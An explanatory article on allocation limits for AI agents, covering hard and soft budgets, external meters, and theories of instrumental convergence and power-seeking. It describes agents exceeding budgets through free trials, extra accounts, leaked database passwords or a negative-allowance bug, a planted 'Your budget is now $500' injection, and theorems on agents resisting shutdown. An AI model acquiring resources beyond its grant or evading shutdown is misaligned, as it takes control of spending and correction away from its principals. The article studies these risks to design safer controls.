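# How far allocation limits can constrain AI agents' acquisition of compute, money and permissions

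## What is an allocation limit?

An allocation limit is a limit on how much compute, money or access an artificial intelligence (AI) agent may use for a task or over a period. A company that lets an agent work unattended cannot approve each purchase and database query as it comes, so it sets the limit beforehand.

People hope that allocation limits will do two things. The first is to limit accidental waste, as when an agent repeats a failing search all night at its owner's expense. The second is to restrain an agent whose aims differ from those of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Most of the evidence concerns waste. The case for restraint relies far more on argument, and a limit that stops careless spending may still fail against an agent that looks for a way around it.

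### Agents and their resources

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a payment, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, breaks an agent into a goal, a memory, an interface to its environment and a "policy generator", which works out a course of action while the agent runs. Because the steps are not set in advance, their number and cost are hard to foresee.

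Suppose a company asks a research agent it owns for one market report. The company grants the agent the three resources at issue: money ($50), compute (2 million tokens) and permissions (read access to one database). Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and providers usually bill by the token.

Compute and money run down with use, so a token the agent spends on reading a press release is no longer available for writing the report. *Concordat* (2026) describes a software framework for agents, of the same name, that charges every model response and tool call against a budget. When one agent hands work to another, the software takes the second agent's allowance out of the first agent's, so that the two cannot spend the same tokens twice. Even this simple subtraction went wrong in an early version, which accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own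 allowance by handing over a negative one. The developers fixed this in the next version.

A permission is a right to perform an operation on a system. Using or sharing a permission does not reduce it. The research agent has the same right to query its database after ten thousand queries, and if it gives its password to five helper agents, each has full access. A limit on permissions therefore has to specify which operations the agent may perform. Any cap on the number of queries is a separate limit on use.

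Having budget left also does not give an agent permission to spend it on anything in particular. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents under controlled access, in which a budget limits how much already-permitted work may run but does not authorise any of it. The research agent may have $40 left and still have no right to buy a list of a competitor's customers. Foster similarly distinguishes capability from authority. Being able to send email or delete a database does not give an agent the authority to do so for every goal.

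Compute, money and permissions are harder to separate in practice, because an agent can often use one to get another. It can buy compute with money. Permission to make payments is almost the same as having money, and a database that the agent is allowed to read could contain a password for another that it isn't allowed to read.

Organisations also ration things other than money and compute. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on agents in software development, treats autonomy as a "budgeted privilege" and counts expected failures and human attention in the budget as well. This wider budget is useful because a report that costs $3 in tokens may take a reviewer an afternoon to check, and a token limit would not count that time.

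### Use, division and acquisition

A limit might govern how much the agent uses, how it divides that amount among tasks, or what it acquires from outside. People often fail to distinguish these when they say an agent is "staying within budget".

Some recent research systems strictly enforce a total budget but let the agent decide how to divide it. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment in which AI agents do research on improving AI models, gives each experiment a fixed total budget. Every service checks the remaining balance before performing an operation that costs money. When the balance reaches zero, the agent cannot start any more of these operations, and any training run in progress stops. The agent decides how much to spend on generating data, training candidate models and evaluating them. It can see its balance at any time, and the environment tests, among other things, how well it spends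 the budget.

*R³-Bench* (2026) follows the same pattern, with one budget shared across several problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. Once the agent has used up the budget, the software blocks further computing commands, though the agent may still write up answers it has already found. A limit applies to whatever someone has chosen to count. This budget counts each command as one unit, however many computations it contains, so it limits commands strictly but computing only loosely.

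Acquisition means obtaining resources beyond those granted, whether by asking, earning, borrowing or taking. A limit on use does not necessarily limit acquisition. Suppose the company perfectly enforces the 2-million-token limit by counting every token billed to its account. If the research agent opens a free trial with another provider and does half its reading there, the company's count does not include those tokens. Similarly, the $50 limit caps the money leaving one account, but the agent might find or earn money held in another.

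People who propose limits as a safety measure have known about this gap for years. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) recommended restricting the computing power and memory of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. They conceded that hardware limits alone are insufficient. They assumed that software restrictions would already keep the system from upgrading its own hardware or buying computing power online. That is a large assumption, because it takes control of acquisition for granted and leaves the hardware limit to restrict use.

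Not all acquisition is misconduct, however. Foster would like an agent that is running out of budget to simplify its approach, accept lower quality or negotiate for more, whereas an ordinary program would fail. For example, a research agent might ask its manager, "The good industry data costs $80; may I buy it?" This is an acceptable way to seek resources, but a rule against every form of acquisition would forbid it.

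### Hard and soft limits

A hard limit works from outside the model and blocks any use beyond the limit, whatever the model decides. A soft limit is only a statement, warning or penalty, so the model can exceed it. The company sets a soft limit if it writes "spend no more than $50" in the agent's instructions, and a hard one if it gives the agent a prepaid card that declines at $50.

Operating systems commonly use soft and hard limits together. *GETRLIMIT(2)*, in the Linux Programmer's Manual, describes how this works for processor time. A program that reaches its soft limit receives a signal that ends it by default, but a program can be written to catch the signal and keep running. Linux then repeats the signal once a second until the program reaches the hard limit, and then kills it.

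For AI agents, the corresponding soft limit is usually a number in the prompt. Training can make an agent more attentive to that number, but *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which studies this kind of training, concludes that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

The programmer Simon Willison (October 2026) argues in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that every pay-by-usage service should let customers set a hard cap, which he words as "after $X/month, cut this thing off and return errors". His reason is that coding agents make it very easy to set up software that then costs money to run, through paid services, hosting or storage. A soft cap that only sends an email is of little use to someone asleep. If the warning arrives at midnight, the service can run up several hundred or several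 thousand dollars more by morning.

A spending cap can take a business's website offline when the budget runs out, but Willison expects that most businesses and individuals would still prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He offers no survey in support, and the answer surely depends on what the software does. An outage could matter far more to a shop on its busiest day than to a hobbyist. His proposal allows for this by letting customers remove the default cap if they tick a box accepting responsibility for the charges. Amazon and Google both introduced spending limits of this general kind in 2026.

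Willison asks for a limit on the use of each service. That would have prevented the overnight bill, but it would not stop an agent from opening accounts at three services and spending up to the cap on each.

### Stocks and flows

Limits can also cap either a total (a stock) or a rate (a flow). The research agent's limit of 2 million tokens caps a stock. A limit of 100,000 tokens an hour would cap a flow. Under that limit alone, the agent could use 2 million tokens in 20 hours and then keep going.

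A stock limit bounds the total loss, but the agent can use up the whole amount in minutes. A flow limit gives people time to notice a problem, but it bounds the loss only if somebody does notice. Willison's monthly cap is a stock limit within each month and a flow limit over the year. At $100 a month, a faulty service could spend the full sum on the first morning of every month and cost $1,200 over the year.

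Trazzi and Yampolskiy's hardware proposals include both kinds. They would cap an AGI's operations per second at what a human brain performs, for which they cite an upper estimate of about 10<sup>17</sup>. They would also cap its storage, and they call anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe because roughly this much space holds an offline copy of Wikipedia. The speed cap is meant to stop the system from thinking too fast and the storage cap to stop it from knowing too much, though the specific figures now look arbitrary.

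### Quotas and stunting

People limited computer use by quota long before AI agents existed. *Disc Quotas in a UNIX Environment* (Elz, 1983) describes a system for rationing disc space among the users of a shared machine, and traces it to a scheme at two Sydney universities in the mid-1970s. Each user had a soft limit, which produced warnings, and a hard limit, at which any further request for space failed. If a user ignored the warnings through three successive logins, the soft limit became a hard one. The document does not cover how an administrator should divide the disc among users.

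The manual also gives an example of how limiting one store differs from limiting storage as a whole. A user who hits the limit while editing a file risks losing the work. One remedy Elz suggests is to save the file on another part of the system where the user still has room, perhaps the temporary directory, which he advises administrators to leave free of quotas if they can. This is good advice for an honest user, and it works because the quota covers only the places where somebody has applied it.

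The best-known precursor of the allocation limit in writing about AI risk is "stunting", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom classed it among methods that control what a system can do, as opposed to methods that shape its goals. According to John Danaher's summary of the chapter, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, stunting includes running the system on slow hardware, reducing its memory and restricting the data it can process.

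Bostrom thought that stunting a system too much would make it an ordinary piece of software with little use, while stunting it too little would leave it able to overcome the handicap. Restricting a system's data may also fail, because a very capable system might infer a great deal from a collection that looks narrow to its designers. A modern allocation limit is usually milder than stunting. It limits what the model may use on one job without making the model less capable, though a tight enough token budget will also limit how long the model can reason.

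*Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on the same chapter, also suggests that controls on ability may only delay a superintelligence until someone less careful builds one without them. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a restricted system could be nearly as useful as an unrestricted one, or could help people reach a safer position.

### Waste and restraint

There is plenty of evidence of waste, though it is often informal. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) reports colleagues who burned through research budgets at an alarming rate, and a student who accidentally used up an entire course's token budget. It also cites a documented case of AI agents getting stuck in an endless discussion with one another. Foster describes how overspending could also happen in cloud computing, where an agent that monitors a company's systems could detect a fault, bring in extra machines and diagnostic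 tools to deal with it, and go over budget before anyone sees the cost.

Hard limits handle these cases fairly well, but *Teaming Up with AI* notes that they also cause waste when an agent reaches its limit halfway through a job and has nothing to show for what it spent. If the research agent runs out of tokens with the report three-quarters written, the company has limited its loss but doesn't have a finished report.

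It is hard to restrain an AI agent with an allocation limit. Danaher illustrates the difficulty with a familiar example from economics, in which a buyer hires someone to find a house. The person hired wants the fee, will not have to live in the house, and knows better than the buyer how many properties he visited. Bostrom worried that engineers would be in the buyer's position with an AI system more capable than themselves. The instrumental convergence argument adds that agents with very different goals would all find extra resources useful.

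A spending limit with gaps in it will still stop most accidental overspending, because nothing steers a careless agent towards the gaps. An agent that would gain from having more resources has a reason to look for them, such as a free trial, a second account or a password in a database. A test in which a careless agent stops at $50 is therefore little evidence of what an agent with that incentive would do under the same limit.

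## Why would an agent take more than its task needs?

The instrumental convergence argument starts from the premise that resources are useful for almost any final goal, meaning something an agent values for its own sake. An agent could use another $50 whether it writes market reports, designs bridges or plays chess, even if money isn't one of its final goals.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an agent that pursues a goal competently will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently, even if nobody programmed it to. It will also tend to improve itself, protect itself and keep its goals unchanged. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes Omohundro's description of these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", along with his opening example of a robot that plays chess. Omohundro argued that without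 special precautions such a robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

In 2012 Bostrom generalized this idea. He argued that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He named self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

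Bostrom's thesis implies that if more money would help an agent, the agent will probably try to get more. Few people deny that money helps. Critics mostly dispute whether agents will therefore seek it, and how far they will go to get it.

### A model of an agent that takes resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) wrote Omohundro's argument as a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, which makes its assumptions easier to see. They admit that the theorems are not difficult and will look trivial to anyone already convinced by Omohundro.

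The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the action the agent takes there. For the research agent from the previous section, one region could be the report it is writing and another an account with an outside provider.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. A resource can be energy, money, a machine or a technique. The resources the agent puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may consume those resources, preserve them or produce new ones, and the agent carries whatever it then has into the next step. Regions can therefore affect one another, but only through the agent's pool.

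The agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores:

U = U<sub>1</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>) + U<sub>2</sub>(s<sub>2</sub>) + … + U<sub>n</sub>(s<sub>n</sub>)

It then follows the feasible plan with the highest total. It makes no mistakes about how the world works and can compare plans without limit.

People sometimes hope that an AI system with no interest in humans would leave them alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built the model partly to test this hope, by asking whether an agent would take resources from a region it is indifferent to. An agent is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there.

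The answer depends on whether the region offers what they call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that gives back the resources it uses and yields some new ones. A solar panel, for example, takes energy to make but later gives it back. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

The first theorem in "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" is fairly weak. Suppose an agent has an optimal plan that takes nothing from a region to which it is indifferent. Suppose the region also offers a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that returns at least the resources it uses, and the agent could start it with resources the plan leaves spare. Then some equally good plan takes the lunch, because adding it to the original plan makes nothing the agent cares about worse. The theorem shows that indifference alone doesn't protect the region, but not that the agent will take anything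 from it, since the original plan is still just as good.

The main theorem adds the condition that the resources are useful. Let u be the highest score the agent can reach in all the other regions without drawing on this one. Suppose some plan for the other regions scores more than u, and a cheap lunch here would supply what that plan needs. Then every optimal plan takes some resource-producing action in this region. A plan that takes no such action can score at most u elsewhere, and this region contributes the same amount either way, so the plan that uses the cheap lunch scores higher.

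A further theorem covers an agent that cares slightly about the region. Let Δ be the difference between the best and worst scores the region could contribute. If the extra resources would raise the score elsewhere by more than Δ, every optimal plan still includes taking them. A large enough gain can therefore outweigh a mild preference for leaving something alone.

These theorems are weaker than the claims made around them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem establishes only that the agent performs at least one resource-producing action in the region, not their broader claim that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources. They support near-total taking with a worked example, the Bit Universe.

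In the Bit Universe, every region contains the same number of bits, m, each set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about, and it is indifferent to one other region. If the regions it cares about start with at least m zeros in total, every optimal plan burns all the bits in the indifferent region, or all but one. If two bits were left unburned there while a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could burn one of them and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1.

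In this model, the agent strips the indifferent region because its task is large enough to use everything there, so the condition about zeros matters a great deal for allocation limits. Suppose instead that the region holds 100 bits and the other regions contain only three zeros. The agent can burn three bits for the three units of energy it needs, fix the three zeros and reach the highest possible score, after which the remaining 97 bits are worth nothing to it. A small task whose outcome is certain would therefore give the agent a reason to stop taking resources.

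### Abundance and trade

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that resources on Earth would still be worth something to an AI agent even if they were more plentiful elsewhere. They are responding to Frank Tipler, one of several writers who had argued that powerful AI systems would have little reason to take from people. Tipler's reason was that the universe has so many resources that such systems would go elsewhere. But an agent that can collect sunlight in the asteroid belt can also collect it on Earth, where each square metre of land receives on the order of 10<sup>7</sup> joules a day. To show that the agent would leave Earth alone, one would have to show that taking Earth's resources would use more resources than it gained.

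For the same reason, a generous budget may not stop a company's agent from acquiring more. A larger budget makes an extra dollar less valuable to the agent, but the agent still has some reason to take it unless doing so has some drawback.

Others had argued that cooperation is itself a convergent means, since an agent can gain a lot by trading. The model allows for this, since an agent trades only as long as trading yields more than taking by force or other means. For a research agent with few abilities, asking the manager for another $50 may well be the best method available, in which case its good behaviour would depend partly on its weakness.

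A cheap lunch must also leave the agent's existing resources intact. If taking an extra $50 might lead the company to close the agent's account, the $50 is not a cheap lunch and the theorem does not apply. The agent would have to weigh the gain against the risk.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other restrictions in their model. No real system can search every plan, so the model only describes what an approximate maximiser would do if it could work out how. The model also treats the agent as separate from its environment, which makes compute awkward to represent. They can imitate compute by letting an agent with certain resources act more often, but they call such solutions ad hoc. A model designed for allocation limits would need a better way to represent compute, since it is one of the main things people want to limit.

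### Why a bounded goal still leaves an incentive

A natural response to the Bit Universe is to give agents modest goals. The research agent, for example, only has to produce one report. Since its success has a maximum value, one might expect it to seek only a limited amount of money.

Suppose the agent's probability of producing a good report with a budget of b dollars is

P(b) = 1 − e<sup>−b/20</sup>

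This curve is only an illustration, but its shape is realistic. Each additional dollar raises the chance of success by less than the one before, and no amount makes success certain. The agent's probability of success is 0.92 with $50 and 0.99 with $100. The second $50 adds about 0.075, cutting the chance of failure from roughly 8% to under 1%.

| Budget | Chance of success | Gain from the last $50 |
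|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| $100 | 0.993 | 0.075 |
| $150 | 0.9994 | 0.006 |

If the agent cares only about the report, it prefers $100 to $50 and $150 to $100, because some chance of failure always remains and more money reduces it. The agent could pay for another data source, check its figures again, or keep a reserve in case a supplier raises its prices. The incentive to get more money therefore has no stopping point, even though the goal is bounded, with success never counting for more than 1.

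A bounded goal can make the incentive to acquire more small enough for a modest deterrent to outweigh it, though it doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose that if the agent tries to get the extra $50, the company might catch it and end the job, leaving no report. An agent that cares only about the report would accept that risk if it were below about 7.6%. Once it had $100, it would accept a risk of only about 0.6% for the next $50.

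An agent also has a stopping point if spending itself counts against it. If it treated each dollar spent as being as bad as a 0.001 drop in its chance of success, it would stop at about $78, where the gain from another dollar equals that penalty. This stopping point is closely related to the limit's shadow price, which is how much the agent would gain from one more unit of budget.

The curve could also become completely flat. If $60 bought everything that could improve the report, the sixty-first dollar would be worth nothing, as with the 97 spare bits. This may be common for simple jobs that a computer can check, such as sorting a list. It is less plausible for a market report, where the agent can always doubt a source.

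The theorem about mild preferences also applies here, with the chance of a good report as the score for one region and a free trial with an outside provider as another region. If the trial is worth as much as a second $50, it adds 0.075. An agent will then open an unapproved account if it assigns a penalty of 0.05 to doing so, but not if it assigns a penalty of 0.10. An agent can therefore prefer to respect the limit and still break it because that preference is too weak.

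### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result without dividing the world into regions. Its agent moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average, across possible reward functions, of how well the agent could do from that state onwards: POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)], where V\* is the best achievable total and R(s) is the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which it can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The theorem compares two actions,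 where the options after one contain a copy of the options after the other and the environment meets some further conditions. For any reward function, Turner and colleagues consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, and prove that the action with more options is strictly better under at least as many reassignments as the other action is. Because shutdown leaves only one option, they conclude that agents maximising their average reward over the long run would tend to avoid it. The theorem applies to optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources.

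### Which kinds of power do agents want?

Both formal results depend on particular assumptions about the environment. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to find what is true in the argument without relying on those assumptions. In his model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. At each point, the agent can bring about some range of probability distributions over these outcomes, called lotteries. An agent with a wider range has more power.

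Tarsney then imagines an agent whose goals are unknown. He draws its utility function (its scores for the outcomes) at random. The draw doesn't favour any outcome in advance or rule out any set of scores between 0 and 1, except that the agent must care about something. Because the scores have these limits, his results already apply to bounded goals. He considers four ways in which position A could give an agent more power than position B.

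| Sense in which A gives more power than B | What Tarsney proves about a random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: A allows every lottery that B allows, and others | It is more likely to choose A than B |
| Interiority: A extends B's range in every direction | It chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion: A's range contains B's, and more, after some outcomes swap places | It is at least as likely to choose A as B |
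| Permuted interiority: A's range extends B's in every direction after some outcomes swap places | It is more likely to choose A than B |

An extra $50 with no conditions attached satisfies inclusion, because the agent could leave it unspent. If the money also improved the agent's chances of getting what it wanted, whatever that was, it would satisfy interiority, and every agent with any preferences would choose it. Tarsney gives money, energy and compute as possible examples, but warns that this idealises a good deal, since few resources help with every goal.

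These results also imply that an agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to gain power in the sense of interiority, much as the research agent would accept a 7% chance of losing its job for a second $50.

Tarsney's equally important negative result proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will do. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets each of the others with equal probability. In position B, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 25%, with the other nine equally likely. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers A, because it can rule the disaster out, whereas B leaves about an 8% chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers B, which gives it a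 25% chance instead of 11%. Which position is more attractive therefore depends on the agent's goals.

Breaking its budget often gives an agent some options but removes others. Taking unapproved money lets it buy more data, but it may then be unable to finish quietly with its present permissions. In that case the larger budget lacks an option the smaller one had, and neither of the simpler definitions of power ranks one budget above the other. The convergence argument applies most clearly when an agent can acquire resources safely and without giving anything up.

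Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence argument predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would find that attractive. If AI agents instead face many competitors, and seeking power is risky and uses up resources, he thinks the argument may predict relatively little about them. Today's agents with budgets of tens of dollars are much closer to the second case.

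He also leaves open whether an agent that seeks power must take it from others. In his example, several friends order a pizza, and each is happy to go along with anyone else's suggestion. Each therefore has complete power over the toppings without taking power from the others. Compute and money are usually harder to share this way, because they get used up.

### Random desires and weak biases

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks a similar question and reaches a more sceptical answer. He imagines an agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires, and asks which choices those desires are likely to make rational. He shows that, given his assumptions about how the desires are distributed, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two particular actions. If only one of them acquires resources, that alone is no reason to expect her to choose it or to avoid it.

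When Sia has more than two options, some biases appear, including one towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose one action leads to a single outcome for certain, and another leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Averaging over two outcomes makes extreme values less likely, so the spread of Sia's expected utility for the uncertain action is only about 71% as large. The certain action is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst option available.

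Gallow finds that Sia has two further biases, towards keeping her present desires and towards actions that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or towards self-preservation. Clark quotes Gallow's conclusion that we should not think Sia more likely than not to promote her own survival.

The result about pairs of actions does not refute instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what good plans have in common. Suppose an agent has 100 possible plans, each equally likely to be the best, and 90 of them begin with getting more money. Any two plans are evenly matched, but there is a 90% chance that the best plan begins with getting money.

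Gallow recognises this effect, which is why he finds a bias towards having more choices. But plans with many later choices can also leave more to chance, which he says counts against them. In an online discussion of his draft, he wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a case raised by a reader. So whether an agent with a budget limit has an incentive to seek or avoid extra resources depends on details such as how reliable those resources are.

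Clark replies to Gallow with an argument that doesn't depend on how possible goals are distributed. If a goal takes time to achieve and humans may cancel it along the way, the agent does better when cancellation is less likely. But Clark concedes that this identifies an incentive without showing how strong it is, so it doesn't predict what the agent will do. His argument is also more about human override than resources, and it assumes that the agent sees no benefit in being corrected.

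*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions a more basic part of the argument, the idea that a resource "promotes" a goal. In the research agent's case, the obvious meaning is that another $50 raises the probability of success. The paper examines accounts based on probability and on how well an action fits a goal, and casts doubt on whether either can support the more alarming forms of instrumental convergence.

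### From some power to a catastrophic amount

An agent could seek more resources than its budget allows without trying to take over the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that are often conflated. The weakest is that some things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. The strongest is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments for existential risk need the strongest claim, but Thorstad thinks their defenders have mostly supported weaker ones.

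His example is robbing a bank. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To show that an AI agent would disempower humanity, one has to show that it would care very little about all the reasons not to.

In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) describes the result in Benson-Tilsen and Soares as a claim about tradeoffs. This seems right, because the agent in their model takes resources from a region when the gain exceeds Δ, the value it places on leaving that region alone. The theorem doesn't specify how large Δ will be in a real system, so an agent that puts a very high value on leaving people alone satisfies every equation in the model without doing harm.

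One of Thorstad's objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues is that it mainly concerns avoiding shutdown, which falls short of disempowering humanity. Another is that its result is easy to reverse. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains more options than the rest of the environment, so the theorem implies that most reassignments of reward would favour going there. Designers could then remove the danger by adding enough harmless states, unless a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same. If it would, the number of states is also little guide to whether the agent will avoid shutdown.

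His deepest objection is that reassigning rewards doesn't show which values an agent is likely to have. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't show that the person could easily have become a robber, because upbringing and moral learning made the first set of values much more likely. Training does something similar for an AI system, however imperfectly, so the proportion of imaginable reward functions that favour an action is a poor estimate of how many trained systems will take it. Turner and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

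In the 2024 paper Thorstad also objects that such models treat an agent as wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to see the reasons against doing so. In the later paper he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It rejected the suggestion to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that language models do not read instructions completely literally, but it is weak evidence of how they would act, because the model was answering a question in a conversation and had nothing to gain from a different answer.

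These objections are strong against a quick argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe, but they are much weaker as reasons to think agents will respect a budget. A person who would never rob a bank may still print a personal letter at the office or claim a doubtful expense. Similarly, an agent needs only a small incentive and a slightly weak scruple to break its allocation limit by opening one unapproved trial account. The company can therefore still have good reason to set a limit even if Thorstad is entirely right about existential risk.

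### For the task, for its own sake or by mistake

The formal models explain why an agent might take resources as a means to something else, but training can also produce an agent that pursues a resource for its own sake. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to pursue the keys as well as the chests, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Keys were useful only for opening chests, so a calculation about the value of spare keys doesn't explain this behaviour.

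In another case that Thorstad reports, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to harvest trees where trees were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as possible, which earned reward in training but led to deforestation in new environments. An agent trained with an almost unlimited supply of tokens might similarly keep using too many in a job with a tight budget, without any plan to acquire more.

Both experiments used simple agents in small artificial worlds. Thorstad expects broad training to make such errors rarer, and points out that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. That expectation is reasonable, but a model that can explain a mistake may still make it during a long task. Clark also treats the formal and small-scale results on power-seeking as limited evidence, and says it is still an open question whether trained frontier systems internally represent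 shutdown as undesirable.

The reason for an overrun affects what the company should do about it, but the company can't tell the reason from the bill alone. Suppose the research agent spends $100 when its limit was $50. It may have judged that the extra money would improve the report. It may have learned to value spending or collecting resources for itself. Or it may have misread the limit or lost track of what it had already spent.

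A tester could separate these explanations by changing the agent's situation. An agent that takes money to complete the task should stop once the report is finished or more data would no longer improve it, while an agent that values the money itself would keep taking it. If the agent misunderstood the limit, stating it more clearly and showing the agent its balance should fix the problem. These changes would make little difference if the agent understood the limit but decided that the report mattered more than obeying it.

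## How is a hard limit on compute or money enforced?

A meter enforces a hard limit. It is a component outside the model that counts what the agent uses and stops further use at the limit. A hard limit can stop an overspending agent even if nobody knows why the agent overspends.

### One request through a meter

Suppose the research agent has spent $30 of its $50 and requests a summary of an archive of press releases from a language model. The request goes to the meter, which calculates the most the call could cost. If the provider charges $5 per million tokens the model reads and $25 per million it writes, reading an archive of 100,000 tokens costs $0.50. The request also caps the answer at 20,000 tokens, which would cost another $0.50, so the call can cost at most $1.

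The agent has $20 left, so the meter reserves $1 and passes the call to the provider. While the call is running, the agent can spend only the other $19. The answer is 4,000 tokens long, which costs $0.10. The meter records the call's total cost of $0.60 and releases the remaining $0.40 of the reservation, leaving the agent with $19.40.

The meter repeats this check before every call. If the agent had only $0.80 left, the meter would refuse the same call, even though it would have cost $0.60.

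*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes a meter of this kind and catalogues 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. The incidents come from public reports on 21 software frameworks for building agents. Because Khan searched specifically for overruns, the catalogue shows that many independent projects have had the problem, but not how common it is.

Checking the balance before each payment isn't enough to enforce a limit, because another payment may use the money first. Dakota, a payment service for programmers, warns in *Get a mandate's remaining budget (ALPHA)* that reading the remaining budget doesn't reserve any of it. Dakota's system also refuses a payment if it can't add up what the agent has already spent, which is safer than letting the payment through.

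Sometimes the meter can't determine what a call cost. If the connection drops after the meter has passed a call on, the provider may or may not have done the work. *Agent libOS* makes a permanent record of each such operation before sending it. After a crash, it marks the outcome as unknown instead of treating the operation as if it never happened or blindly resending the request. For money, the cautious choice is to keep the whole $1 reserved until someone has checked the provider's records, because if the meter released it and the provider later charged for the call, the count would be too low.

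### Why the count must sit outside the model

A meter outside the model is more reliable than a tally kept by the agent, because a model can lose track of what it has used during a long job or fail to keep to its budget. Someone could also mislead the research agent by putting the sentence "Your budget is now $500" on a web page it reads, and the model might then treat $500 as its limit. The sentence wouldn't change the meter's count, because the meter doesn't take the page as input.

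Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends in *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* that customers place cost controls outside the agent's control loop, partly so that nobody can get around them by manipulating the prompt, and check the budget before each call. It also suggests separate limits for each reasoning cycle, each task and each day. The per-cycle limit catches a single runaway loop, while the daily limit catches heavy use spread over many tasks that each look normal. A company can slow the agent's calls as the agent nears the daily limit, to avoid stopping useful work abruptly.

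A meter outside the model enforces a limit only if the agent's requests have to pass through it. If the research agent holds the provider's access key, it can call the provider directly, and the meter won't count those calls. The company should therefore give the key to the meter instead of the agent. It must also prevent the agent from editing the meter's settings, because a limit that the agent can change from 50 to 500 is only a soft limit.

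### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) combines a meter with a fuller description of the job. It opens with an incident from late 2025, in which two agents in a four-agent research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The team that had deployed the system found out when it received a bill for $47,000. The system had no budget limit and no stopping condition.

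A contract in their framework has seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

| Part | What it specifies | Example for the market report |
|---|---|---|
| I | The input | The topic and the company's questions |
| O | The output and its minimum quality | A report in which at least 90% of the figures are correct |
| S | The tools and skills the agent may use | Web search and one database |
| R | A budget for each resource | $50, 2 million tokens and 100 searches |
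| T | The starting time and duration | Eight hours from 9 a.m. |
| Φ | Weighted conditions for success | Every question has an answer; the manager approves the report |
| Ψ | Events that end the run regardless of success | A budget runs out, time runs out or the manager cancels |

The agent succeeds if the weights of the conditions it has met add up to at least a chosen threshold. For the two conditions in the table, the company could give answering every question a weight of 0.7 and the manager's approval a weight of 0.3, and set the threshold at 0.7. The agent would then succeed by answering every question, even if the manager had not yet approved the report.

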